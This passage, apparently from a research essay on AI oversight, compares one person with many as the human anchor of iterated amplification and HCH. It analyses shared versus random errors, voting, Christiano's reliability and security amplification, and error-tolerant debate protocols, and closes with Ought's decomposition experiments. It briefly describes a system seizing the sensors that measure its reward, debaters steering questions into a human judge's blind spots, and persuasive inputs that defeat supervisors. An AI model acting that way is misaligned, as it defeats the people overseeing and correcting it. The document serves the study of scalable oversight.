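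A single person isn't automatically consistent either. If every call goes to a slightly different version of H, perhaps because a model is unsure about some detail of his psychology, then asking him his favourite colour twice will sometimes produce different answers. HCH's copies of H give the same answer because they all start from the same state, in the same surroundings. A committee could be set up the same way, with every node starting from the same meeting, with the same members in the same mood. It would then always give the same answer to the same question, though its members would have to spend some of their limited time reaching agreement. Much of the consistency that people associate with a single H therefore comes from the saved state, which a committee could also have, at least in the idealised model.

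A real pool has no saved state, and its members come and go. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that if a computation takes T steps, changes of around 1/T in the oracle's probabilities can add up to a large change in the final answer. Suppose that a tree asks 1,000 safety questions about a sound transit design and approves it only if nobody raises an alarm. Each question goes to a random member of a pool of 1,000 people, who each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 questions. The tree approves the design about 90 per cent of the time. If someone who objects to everything then replaces one member, the chance of an alarm on any one question rises by only about one in a thousand, but the tree approves the design only about 33 per cent of the time.

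The paper deals with this by restricting the procedure. M is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle changes the probability of M's final answer by at most K times the largest change in the probability of any single reply. Every procedure that runs for T steps meets this condition with K on the order of T, so the restriction is useful only when K is much smaller than T. In the alarm example K would be in the hundreds. If the procedure instead approved the design unless, say, fifty people objected, the new member would barely affect the result, but the procedure would also approve the design over the objection of a lone expert who had found a real fault.

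The condition is still in use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the protocol, including the rule for settling a dispute about one step. The verifier draws independent samples of that step and compares their average with the probability one debater claimed. The number of samples grows with K², and even for K = 1 the formula gives about 20 million. An actual person couldn't give that many independent answers to the same question, because he would remember his earlier ones. Random draws from a fixed pool of people would at least be independent, so on this point the pool fits the mathematics better than a single person does.

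## The view that amplification needs more than one person

If H is only a slot in a formula, a city may fill it with several people but doesn't have to. A third view is that the city must use several people, because a system anchored by one person would not deserve trust. The full case given here is a reconstruction. Its best-developed part is a challenge from Wei Dai, who doubts that human reasoning is reliable enough to be worth copying. The rest depends on the value of outside criticism and on what is owed to people who must live with the system's answers.

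### Whether anyone reasons well enough to copy

In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment programme. Dai described its aim as building a human-level alignment researcher in four years, and asked whether amplification and related methods were still the main plan. Jan Leike, who co-led the programme, replied that OpenAI would keep pursuing them and that they would probably be a large part of how it aligned such a researcher, though not all of it. Christiano added that, unlike the argument for amplification, Leike's argument for safety didn't depend on HCH being good.

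Dai then asked for the positive argument that HCH is good. He wrote that nearly everyone is overconfident about all kinds of topics, including morality and other questions that matter for alignment. He invited Christiano to guess how future historians would explain why HCH had been a good thing to approximate even though human reasoning is so unreliable.

One of Dai's examples is Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A highly reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The open box holds a thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Most professional decision theorists would apparently take both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already inside. Dai considers this an error, and the usual objection is that people who reason this way tend to leave with only a thousand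 dollars. Whoever is right, many people who have studied the problem for years are wrong about it. But the example doesn't favour groups, because a committee of decision theorists would take both boxes by majority vote. If Dai is right, the committee is as bad a target as its typical member.

Dai had made a broader case in earlier posts about what he calls human safety problems. Machine-learning models often fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, and he expects human values to fail in the same way. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Few people have trustworthy instincts about whether the player may shut it down, or whether it matters if he saves the game first or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere. Dai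 came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, ill-defined region of possible situations, and badly in the situations around it. A very capable system would put questions from outside that region to H, or to a model trained on H.

One reader disagreed, and thought that reflection was the danger and that instinct protected against it. For example, someone following a grand theory of society might recoil on finding that it implies killing a class of people. Dai later accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, although both can fail in the same direction. A single person therefore has some protection against his own bad arguments. Decomposition could weaken that protection, because a copy who verifies one step of the theory never sees the conclusion that would have made him recoil.

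Dai allows that people might eventually reach correct judgements through explicit reasoning if they had enough time and other friendly people to talk to, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at it would. Copies of H would be friendly enough, but they would bring the same starting opinions to every conversation, which is a reason to put different people at the nodes. That reason is weaker if different people make the same mistakes. Another researcher told Dai that images designed to fool one image classifier tend to fool classifiers with other designs too, so combining several mostly doesn't help. A wrong but extremely persuasive argument might similarly convince every member of a panel.

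Christiano has two replies that don't require a panel. The first accepts that H's safety problems have to be dealt with during training, partly by training H and, because most of the faults can't be removed, partly by using H in ways that tolerate them. The second is a remark about Leike's method, recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. For Leike, the important question was whether a smart system could get malicious code past a motivated supervisor who has a similarly smart assistant. If the assistant can point to the line that leaks passwords, the supervisor only has to recognise the fault.

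That relies much less on one person's reasoning, but it has a drawback. Christiano thought Leike gave a larger role to judging actions by their results, and he was more worried about this, because a system rewarded for good results may eventually do best by seizing the sensors that measure them. Someone also still has to decide what counts as a fault. Everyone agrees that a leaked password is one, but people disagree about a bus route that bypasses a poor suburb.

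Christiano also thought it unlikely that amplification would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but he saw little sign yet of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. Dai wrote that the burden of proof in practice falls on sceptics, who have to persuade laboratories to stop, when the laboratories ought to have much stronger theoretical foundations before they proceed. If Dai is right, an unanswered doubt about H is a reason to hold back, even though nobody has shown that several people would be a better choice.

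### Critics who don't share the blind spots

People can correct some errors once they know where to look. A blind spot is harder to correct, because nobody can list all of his own. Suppose H has never had to think about wheelchairs. He compares the two transit designs on speed, cost and risk, and no copy asks whether passengers can reach the platforms without stairs. He could tell every copy to look for anything he has missed, but each would search with the same habits of attention.

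Science and the law rely on other people to find such gaps in a person's work. Journals send papers to referees who didn't write them, and appeals go to judges who didn't decide the original case. Dai describes a similar practice in *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). As an intern in the cryptography department of a large software company, he was assigned to break a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output should be impossible to predict. Someone in another department had invented it for a product, rejecting the standard advice to use an established algorithm. Dai had no experience with this kind of code-breaking, but he quickly found an attack, and the inventor gave up his design.

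Cryptographers learn from such episodes how easily they become overconfident. Their rule is to deploy a new algorithm only after extensive review and a consensus that it is probably secure. Dai wants people to treat their philosophical ideas the same way, and not to build highly consequential systems that depend on them. A system anchored by one person's considered judgement seems to break that rule unless others have reviewed the judgement first.

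A defender of the single H can answer that H can arrange the review. He can read accessibility law and passengers' complaints, or pay a disability organisation to criticise his draft. His copies can do the same at any node where they have access to outside sources. The critics' objections then enter the tree as text, and every node is still a copy of H. This is a good reply for omissions like the stairs, because H will probably see the point once somebody mentions wheelchairs.

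The argument is less convincing when H has to decide whether the critic is right. The inventor of the number generator gave up because Dai had an attack that worked. Dai says critics in philosophy rarely have anything so decisive, because they can usually show only that an idea has a strange implication, which its proponent can accept. H also chooses which critics to hire and when to stop listening to them, so they lack the power of a referee who can block publication. One person at the nodes may therefore be enough for outside criticism, provided that someone else can insist on an answer.

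A group may not supply the missing criticism either. According to *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, existing societal values neglect intense suffering, and AI systems that faithfully followed those values could lock in that neglect. Adding more people from the same society might not expose it. Elsewhere, Dai quotes the writer Will Storr on morality. Storr notes that Marie Stopes, the British birth control campaigner, also wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children. Many educated people of her time shared that view, so a committee of them might have approved it.

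Groups can also discourage the member who does see the problem. Storr describes moral beliefs as moves in a status game, in which people earn the approval of their own side. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, has a similar worry about people who set out to solve the hardest problems of AI. If they don't admit at the start that the problems may take decades, their livelihoods and standing could come to depend on believing that they have good solutions. A person working alone has no colleagues to impress, though he may be just as attached to his own ideas. It helps to have a critic who has different information and loses nothing by objecting, but a large committee may not contain one.

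### Trade-offs that affect other people

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone reasoned well and overlooked nothing, because weighing the answers to subquestions requires value judgements as well as facts. The transit example of Christiano and colleagues includes disruption from construction, effects on the landscape, and the project's social consequences. These burdens fall on particular people, most of whom are not part of the tree.

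Suppose one design saves 40,000 city-centre commuters four minutes a day each, while the other saves 8,000 people in a neglected suburb fifteen minutes each. The totals are 160,000 and 120,000 minutes, so the city-centre design wins if H counts every minute equally. If he thinks a minute matters 50% more to people with no other way to get to work, the suburb's total is equivalent to 180,000 minutes and the suburban design wins. Any extra weight above one third is enough to change the result. H can look up the number of commuters, but he can't get the right weight from a survey of bus times.

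A person can make this choice for himself without anyone's permission, but if he makes it for 48,000 passengers, they can reasonably object even if his weight is defensible. Amplification also spreads his choice beyond one decision. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements as it learns to make sophisticated decisions, and that it will eventually help weigh the considerations. A weight that H chose for one city could then influence answers about many others without anyone asking him again.

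One response is to give people separate outcomes instead of a shared judgement. In a discussion with Dai, another participant suggested that even a merely adequate solution might have AI build each person a private utopia, as isolated from others as that person wished. Dai doubted that this would work for people who want status, since someone has to rank below them, and he worried that they would create low-status beings to dominate. The proposal also doesn't help with the transit system, because the city will build only one of the two designs.

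A more practical reply is that the person in charge may choose to defer to others. H could ask residents what weight they prefer, or let the city council set it, and then write the result into every copy's instructions. The system would then apply the public's weight even though every node is a copy of H. This shows that one person can carry out other people's value judgements, but not that he has a right to replace them. If H can ignore the council whenever he disagrees with it, the residents are relying on him not to.

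Filling the nodes with many contractors wouldn't settle this, because an average of their opinions has no special authority over the people who live in the suburb. Different contractors could still be useful, because the council can set only the weights it knows about, and other value judgements are hidden in choices that look purely practical. If two contractors split the same question into different subquestions, the difference may reveal a choice the council ought to make.

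### Who answers and who has authority

The political argument is that such a system could free a ruler from one of the strongest checks on his power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out their orders, and these people could refuse. A leader whose judgement could anchor a system able to do their work would need fewer of them. Shulman warned that copies of one person might serve a permanent totalitarian state because their motives would be identical. Dai suggests that artificial general intelligence, or the economy that follows it, may by its nature favour concentrated power and defy any good solution. His list of neglected dangers, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes the possibility that power granted by AI "corrupts (or reveals)" the person who receives it, in which case choosing a decent person at the start may not be enough.

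As with the weights, a single leader might share his authority voluntarily. But he would already have the means to take it back. Someone who thinks power may corrupt him therefore has a reason to bind himself early, for instance by giving other people a veto he can't cancel.

Dai does not support every proposal to spread power. In the discussion of *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, somebody proposed building organisations that would distribute AI power more widely. Dai answered that this would make almost every problem on his list worse. He asked whether the average person, or humanity collectively, would be more concerned about the foundations of ethics than the typical head of an AI company is. He had argued earlier that a world with many AI systems, each serving its own owner, would give every owner an incentive to manipulate other people's values, and that such manipulation is probably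 easier to automate than the defence against it. This danger applies less directly to several people who share authority over a single system, although they could still use it to manipulate each other.

The disagreement is partly about how far good rules can help people who reason badly. *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical questions or whether institutional design is enough. If institutional design is enough, the most important thing is who can object and who can stop the system. If it isn't, neither one person nor a committee is a safe anchor until somebody understands much better how to reason about values.

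Two imaginary cities illustrate what the arguments require. Alder trains its system on a thousand varied contractors but gives the mayor all the authority. Birch trains its system on one contractor and gives authority to an elected council, which publishes the contractor's manual for criticism. In Alder, somebody will probably ask about wheelchairs, but the mayor can delete the question and give the neglected suburb no weight. Birch's residents can contest the weight given to the suburb and vote out the councillors who chose it. But the contractor may leave something out at a low level of the tree, where the council never sees it.

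The arguments from values and from political power therefore favour Birch, because they concern who may decide for others. The argument from unreliable reasoning gives some support to Alder's use of varied contractors, if their errors differ, and the argument from blind spots supports it too. But Birch could gain much of that benefit without a thousand contractors by giving a sample of its contractor's questions to people with different backgrounds and sending the disagreements to the council.

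## How one person's errors and omissions spread through the tree

How much Birch would gain from outside checks on its contractor's answers depends on how mistakes spread when copies of one person build on each other's answers. Some mistakes disappear as answers move up the tree, while others grow. An omission may be impossible to detect from inside the tree.

### A false belief, a habit and an omission

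Suppose H believes that tram tracks last 40 years, when in this city's climate they last 25. A copy at the bottom of the tree is asked how often the tracks need replacing and answers from memory. If each replacement costs 60 million, the copy above budgets 120 million over the next 90 years instead of 180 million. The total cost is then 60 million too low, and the final comparison uses that total.

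Asking another copy won't expose this error, because every copy has the same belief. The belief may even look well supported, since copies working on maintenance, traffic disruption and breakdown risk may all rely on it, and whoever combines their reports will find that they agree. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in AI safety research. Findings that share assumptions tend to be wrong together, so an assessment that treats them as independent can be badly overconfident even if each finding states its own uncertainty correctly. If three reports each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if the risk comes entirely from one shared assumption. The false belief is written down in somebody's answer, though, so anyone with the city's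 maintenance records can check it.

A habit is harder to find. H thinks planners exaggerate the benefits of whatever they are planning, so he takes 10 per cent off any benefit that someone reports to him. Doing this once is sensible, but in a tree with three levels below the root, a figure from the bottom passes through three copies who combine answers, and each takes off 10 per cent without knowing that the others do the same. A benefit of 200 million shrinks to about 146 million after the root copy's deduction, and a design that costs 160 million no longer seems worth building. If H had worked on the whole problem alone, he would have made one deduction, arrived at 180 million and approved the design.

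Each deduction is reasonable on its own. To see the fault, someone has to follow a single figure from the bottom of the tree to the top, and no one is assigned to do that. Once someone noticed the fault, a rule that every copy must record his adjustments would be enough to fix it.

An omission, such as H's failure to think of wheelchairs, is harder still to find, because a higher node can't notice it. If two versions of the city differed only in whether the stations had lifts, and the cost of the lifts disappeared in the rounding, the root copy would start with the same question in both and ask the same subquestions. The copies below him would do likewise, and since none of their questions is about access, they would return the same answers. The root copy would therefore see the same reports and make the same recommendation in both cities. Even if he read the reports more carefully, or a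 thousand copies voted on them, they couldn't tell which city they were in.

An actual tree would give copies a few chances to notice the omission. A copy who prices the stations might read a builder's quotation that includes lifts and start to wonder why. H would also probably give a good answer if a copy asked him who would be unable to use the stations, but by assumption no copy asks.

A reminder would correct a lapse of attention, but if H doesn't think that access for wheelchair users matters, he will read the reminder and give it no weight. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, lists both "limited attention" and "moral blind spots" among the reasons why people who judge AI outputs make systematic errors.

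### Voting in a tree of forty nodes

Random errors are easier to deal with, because copies can outvote them. Suppose a tree without voting has three branches at each node and three levels below the root, which makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 nodes. Suppose also that H gets 1 per cent of the questions wrong, and that a single wrong answer anywhere makes the root answer wrong. If the errors are independent, all 40 answers are right with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the root answer is wrong about 33 per cent of the time.

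Now put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. If their errors are random, at least two of the three are wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the root answer is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time. But if the copies share all their errors, the three of them are always right or wrong together, and voting changes nothing. If half of the errors are shared, then 0.5 per cent of the questions defeat every copy, and on the rest each copy has a further 0.5 per cent chance of a mistake of his own. Voting removes nearly all the mistakes of the second sort and none of the first.

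| How the copies' errors arise | Root answer wrong, one copy per node | Root answer wrong, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 33% | 1.2% |
| Half random, half shared | 33% | 18% |
| All shared | 33% | 33% |

Adding voters would hardly improve the results in the middle row. Even with a thousand copies at every node, the shared errors alone would make about 18 per cent of the root answers wrong.

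The calculation assumes that every question has one right answer, that copies who are wrong all choose the same wrong answer (the worst case for a vote), and that no copy higher up notices anything odd about the answers he receives. The least certain assumption is that the questions at different nodes fall into H's blind spot independently of each other. Blind spots may cluster. If H were hopeless on one project in a hundred and perfect on all the others, he would still get 1 per cent of node questions wrong, but only 1 per cent of root answers would be wrong instead of 33. If something steered the tree towards H's weak subjects, so that a tenth of the questions fell into his blind spot, nearly 99 per cent of root answers would be wrong.

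For HCH as Christiano defined it, the last row of the table is the relevant one. The saved state that keeps the copies consistent with each other also makes them repeat any slip in the arithmetic, so every error is a shared one. For a vote to be any use, something has to differ between the voters, such as the wording of the question or how rested each copy is. (How far the errors of actual models coincide is an empirical matter, on which there are now measurements.)

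When the errors are random, voting works extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They chose a version that takes more than a million moves and made each move a separate task for a language model. For every move, they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of all others. If the model gives the right move with probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

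1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99 per cent, a lead of three votes would still allow about one error in a million moves. A lead of four would reduce the chance of any error in those moves to about 1 per cent. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues say informally that this requires the right answer to be likely at every step, and no wrong answer to be more likely. By the same formula, if the model is right 40 per cent of the time on some step, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of a right answer to about 16 per cent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2 per cent. A firm false belief puts H in this position. Their system also discards answers with warning signs in their structure, such as the wrong format, because these often accompany errors that several samples share. That helps when a model's output has become confused, but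 it doesn't catch a person's blind spot, because the person's answers are still well formed.

Checking can work better than voting if the checker has something the copies lack. Suppose an outsider reviews every node and catches 80 per cent of the errors that all copies share. In the last row of the table, the error rate at each node then falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the root answer is wrong about 8 per cent of the time instead of 33. The outsider doesn't have to be more able than H, but does have to be wrong about different things. Reviewing only the 13 lists of subquestions takes less work and can still catch omissions, which are much easier to spot in a list of what a copy asked than in a report on what he found. Checking claims against the world outside the tree can also work. For example, looking at a line that the city opened 30 years ago would show that H's belief about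 tracks is wrong.

### Making copies more reliable and harder to trick

Christiano recognised early on that large trees would accumulate errors. In October 2016 he divided the problem into reliability amplification, which aims to reduce the probability that a system fails, and security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs on which the system fails.

Combining agents makes the result less reliable by default. If a group of ten works well only when all its members do, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the group is bad almost 10 per cent of the time. A few more rounds of amplification could make failure almost certain. Christiano models an unreliable agent as a random draw that gives a well-behaved agent with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε. The task is to use such draws to build an agent whose chance of being bad is much smaller than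 ε.

Christiano proposes to draw three agents, let them talk, and have each suggest an action. Each agent then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent has a probability ε of being hostile, the chance that two or three are hostile is about 3ε², or 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. The more important case is a single hostile agent, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the two good agents couldn't tell whom to trust and the choice were random, the hostile one would win a third of the time, and the overall chance of failure would be back at about ε. The gain therefore depends entirely on whether good agents can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they always can, the failure rate falls to the order of ε². Christiano expected a smaller improvement in general, by some constant factor.

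An ordinary computer can repeat a sum three times and keep the majority result because the sum has only one correct answer, but the questions in the transit tree often have many acceptable answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing at random from all hundred. If the agents can't agree on which answers are good, three different suggestions look equally suspicious and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. When a task takes several steps, three agents may each propose a good first move from a different plan, and once the group adopts one, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue. The agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The proposal also assumes that they are about equally able, since one hostile agent who is far cleverer than the other two could probably persuade them to agree with it.

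All this discussion takes time that the agents could have spent on the question itself, so the procedure gives up some capability. Christiano hopes that alternating it with capability amplification produces a net gain in both. Let a round of capability amplification add Δ′ to capability and multiply the error rate by R′, and let a round of reliability amplification subtract Δ and divide the error rate by R. The condition for a net gain is

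Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 100, one round of reliability amplification makes up for two rounds of capability amplification. The combination is worthwhile as long as those two rounds add more capability than the round of reliability amplification removes. He thought it quite plausible that such a procedure exists. If it doesn't, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

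None of this helps with shared error, which the definitions exclude. They require a good agent in the mixture to behave well on every input, so they allow for variation in which agent is drawn but not in which question it receives. Readers noticed that three identical agents are therefore no better than one, and that voting makes the result worse on a question the agent usually gets wrong. If H gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten, a majority vote of three copies gives it about 97 per cent of the time.

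Security amplification concerns mistakes that all copies make on the same input. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad behaviour, and he wants each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty. If every round doubled it, such an input would be about a thousand times harder to find after ten rounds. The procedure must work without anyone discovering the dangerous inputs, because an attacker might find them first.

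In one of Christiano's examples, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". He suggests a remedy called meta-execution, in which no copy sees the whole input. One copy sees a single word and answers questions about it. Another knows only that something is not doing a certain activity, and can consult the copies who know what the activity is. Together they can understand a sentence containing the phrase, though none of them has read the whole sentence. A copy can also judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises while other copies hold the contents of all three, which might protect him from an argument that is far more persuasive than it should be. If a snap reaction can't be broken down, the surrounding copies can ask many variants of the question and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't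 work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

The method may help with a false belief if smaller questions lead H to check the records instead of relying on his memory. It could make a habit worse, because splitting questions more finely means that copies combine answers at more points, and H would take off his 10 per cent at each one. It offers little help with the omission. Christiano requires a starting system that rarely fails on ordinary inputs, but an H who never thinks about wheelchairs fails on ordinary questions about public transport, without an attacker having to search for them.

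### Answers that support each other

The faults described so far all begin with a copy who believes something false, weighs something badly or fails to ask. HCH can also go wrong without any particular copy making the first mistake, because its definition may have more than one solution. Besides the answer that brainwashes its reader, the comments on Christiano's HCH post include cousin_it's example of an HCH that is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. A copy who asks receives this answer, finds it convincing and passes it on, so all the answers in the tree agree.

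A loop can have the same effect less dramatically. One copy is asked "Is this passenger forecast reliable?" and replies that it is if the survey behind it was sound. Another copy, asked about the survey, replies that it was sound if its results match the forecast. The answers are consistent whether both are yes or both are no. Neither copy has reasoned badly given what the other told him, and a vote would be unanimous in either case.

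cousin_it also asked whether a method that only approximates HCH would arrive at the right solution. Christiano answered that he wouldn't count on a method to find it by itself. The 40-node tree is safe from this problem because its leaves answer without help, so the answers above them can't go round in a circle. The training process is more exposed, since it keeps asking H to answer with help from a model that learned from earlier answers. If the model starts out guessing yes to both questions about the forecast, H will confirm the guess. Vaniver suggested that copies could pass down the whole chain of questions so far, which would let them notice a loop.

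### Arguments that can survive wrong answers

The 33 per cent in the table results partly from the rule that one wrong answer makes the root answer wrong, but a tree could follow a more tolerant rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily a mistake can go undetected under different rules. In its setting, an AI system called Alice defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and another called Bob picks one to examine further.

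Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, she must have described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. If Bob checks one paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false description could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

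The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. It is 4 in the two-thirds case, and q when a claim holds only if all q of its subclaims hold. Bob's chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so it is at least 1/ρᵈ in a tree with d levels. For the 40-node tree, in which everything must be right, that bound is 1/27, no better than picking one of the 27 leaves at random. A tree of the same depth with 99 branches at each node and two-thirds majorities has 970,299 leaves, yet Bob's chance is at least 1/64. Li and colleagues let Bob win outright if Alice's argument is too sensitive. They recommend being suspicious of any argument that would fail if one piece of evidence changed and that also depends on a fuzzy human judgement at every step.

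They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the human questions and read the answers. But this model treats the human's answer at a leaf as the truth, so Bob can catch Alice when she departs from H's judgement but cannot show that H is wrong. A majority rule gives some protection against H's own errors if they are scattered. However, if H has a false belief about a statistical method, he will approve every paper that uses it, and those papers may make up the majority.

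In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explicitly require the computation to tolerate human error. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the human's answers change. A single AI system can then convince a checker who verifies only on the order of 1/ε answers. To make a task robust, they suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. A developer with only one H can still rephrase questions, which helps if H misunderstood the wording, but H will miss the stairs in any wording that doesn't mention them.

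Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AISI post that treats H as a function, goes further and builds the human's errors into the debate. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. Alice is trying to establish a claim and Bob to refute it, under two extra rules:

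- Bob may choose a set of questions and replace H's answers to them with anything he likes.
- A question drawn from μ may fall into Bob's set with probability at most ε.

Bob may choose any set of errors of the permitted size, so he doesn't have to know where H is actually wrong. An argument that survives his best choice would also survive H's real errors. If both debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

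Suppose Alice argues for the cheaper transit design, and Bob can replace all of H's answers on one subject. If she relies only on H's judgement of the passenger survey, she loses. She may win if she has separate evidence from the survey, a similar city and ticket sales, and needs only two of the three to hold up. This approach works against shared errors as well as random ones, because Bob's power doesn't depend on whether another copy of H would have given the same wrong answer.

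Omissions differ from errors because Bob can rewrite H's answer to a question only if the procedure includes that question. If H supplies the list of subquestions, the list is an answer, and Bob could replace it with one that includes wheelchair access. In the basic model, though, H answers the questions at the leaves and somebody else designs the tree. The protocol then depends on the assumption that the tree would give a safe answer if H's answers were good enough, but a tree with no question about access may not give one.

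Bob's set of questions would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a debate reaches a question for H, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may rewrite the answer, and testing Cliff on questions sampled from μ shows whether he allows this too often. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers matter. Irving could not see how to build him up gradually during the debate, because different branches may put overlapping questions to H.

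### Which questions count towards ε

Everything in this protocol is relative to μ, which Irving suggests could be either a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to H. The two could be very different. H may be right about 99 per cent of ordinary questions while the debaters, who learn which questions help them win, ask mostly about the remaining 1 per cent. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then not guarantee a low error rate on the questions debaters ask.

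The 40-node calculation has the same weakness, since it assumes that questions fall into H's blind spot at the ordinary rate. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats a trained system's remaining failures as random, whereas in the worst case for safety, an advanced model chooses where they occur. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore has to assume that human input is good over the relevant distribution of questions and that small changes in the inputs don't upset the computation.

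Dai raised another difficulty. He replaced H with a source that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and supposed that Alice and Bob disagree about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the source's answers, so Bob can rewrite every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the source. Likewise, in the city example, if questions about trams make up half a per cent of everything people ask and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can rewrite everything H has said about trams. Using the debaters' own distribution may reduce the problem but not remove it, because a 1 per cent allowance across all debates could still cover every answer in one debate out of a hundred.

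Dai also asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no known answers to check H's against. Irving replied that if the developers know μ, which he says is hard, they can sometimes get some idea of ε by comparing H with a team that has more expertise and time. So even a system that takes all its answers from one person may need other people to find out how often that person is wrong.

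The estimate counts only the errors that the team catches. Suppose H answers 1,000 sample questions and the team corrects 12 of them. If H and the team agree on a wrong answer to another 8, H's true error rate is 2 per cent, and developers who set ε at 1.2 per cent would leave Bob too little power to represent all of H's errors. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that a person's error rate isn't constant. It rises when he is tired, ill or rushed. Those conditions tend to produce scattered mistakes, but someone who manipulates him can produce mistakes in a chosen direction. UK AISI lists several related research questions, including whether pooling the answers of several raters, or letting them talk first, would improve the training signal.

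Irving offers a second way to set ε, which he admits "isn't amazing". Developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. That would show how much human error they can guard against while the system still makes progress, which may be less than H actually makes.

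## What the experiments with many participants tested

The calculations about error assume that H can split a question into useful parts and combine the answers. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers studied whether people can do this, using programming problems, film reviews and novels. Each experiment had many participants, so the results are only indirect evidence about a tree of copies of one person.

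### A relay with ten-minute turns

In the autumn of 2018, a small team with help from Ought ran a relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually take a computer program to solve. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player read the problem and worked on it for ten minutes, keeping notes in a shared document and writing code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then took over the notes and the code for ten minutes. The relay continued this way until a player's answer passed the website's automatic check.

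The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four, but they had little time. They spent 48 hours in total over 288 turns, an average of about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players. The organisers thought that one of them working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. They had made no rigorous comparison, so they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone.

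A shortage of total time doesn't explain every failure, though. Forty-one players worked on one problem in turn, for nearly seven hours in total. One line of their code mishandled the first digit of a number, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player inherited a program that looked nearly complete, but finding the bug required understanding the whole program, and ten minutes per player wasn't long enough for that.

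One player later described spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no next step. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, clear job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could finish without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also invented conventions as they went, such as using square brackets and crossings-out to show which notes a newcomer could skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying up.

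According to a less flattering second-hand account, players kept repeating each other's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. If so, some of the four successes did not come from splitting problems. A tree of copies of that player would have answered at the root without any help, while copies of somebody else might have kept passing notes along indefinitely.

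### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The relay players could see the original problem and all the earlier work, whereas a copy in HCH sees only the question it receives. Ought's own experiments were closer to HCH in this respect. They began small, with people who already knew what amplification was and what problem it was supposed to solve. Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, said the aim was to get good feedback on the design, which changed from week to week. He thought scaling up before the design was ready would have been a mistake, and planned to move on to longer experiments with paid contractors.

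People who know the research share an idea of what a good subquestion looks like. That makes them more like copies of one person than strangers would be, but it also means their success wouldn't show that contractors could do the same.

The biggest change in the design was from splitting up tasks to splitting up evaluation. Participants now judged somebody else's written argument piece by piece, rather than producing an answer that way. This fits a form of amplification in which a model learns by trial and error and gets a reward when people approve of its answer.

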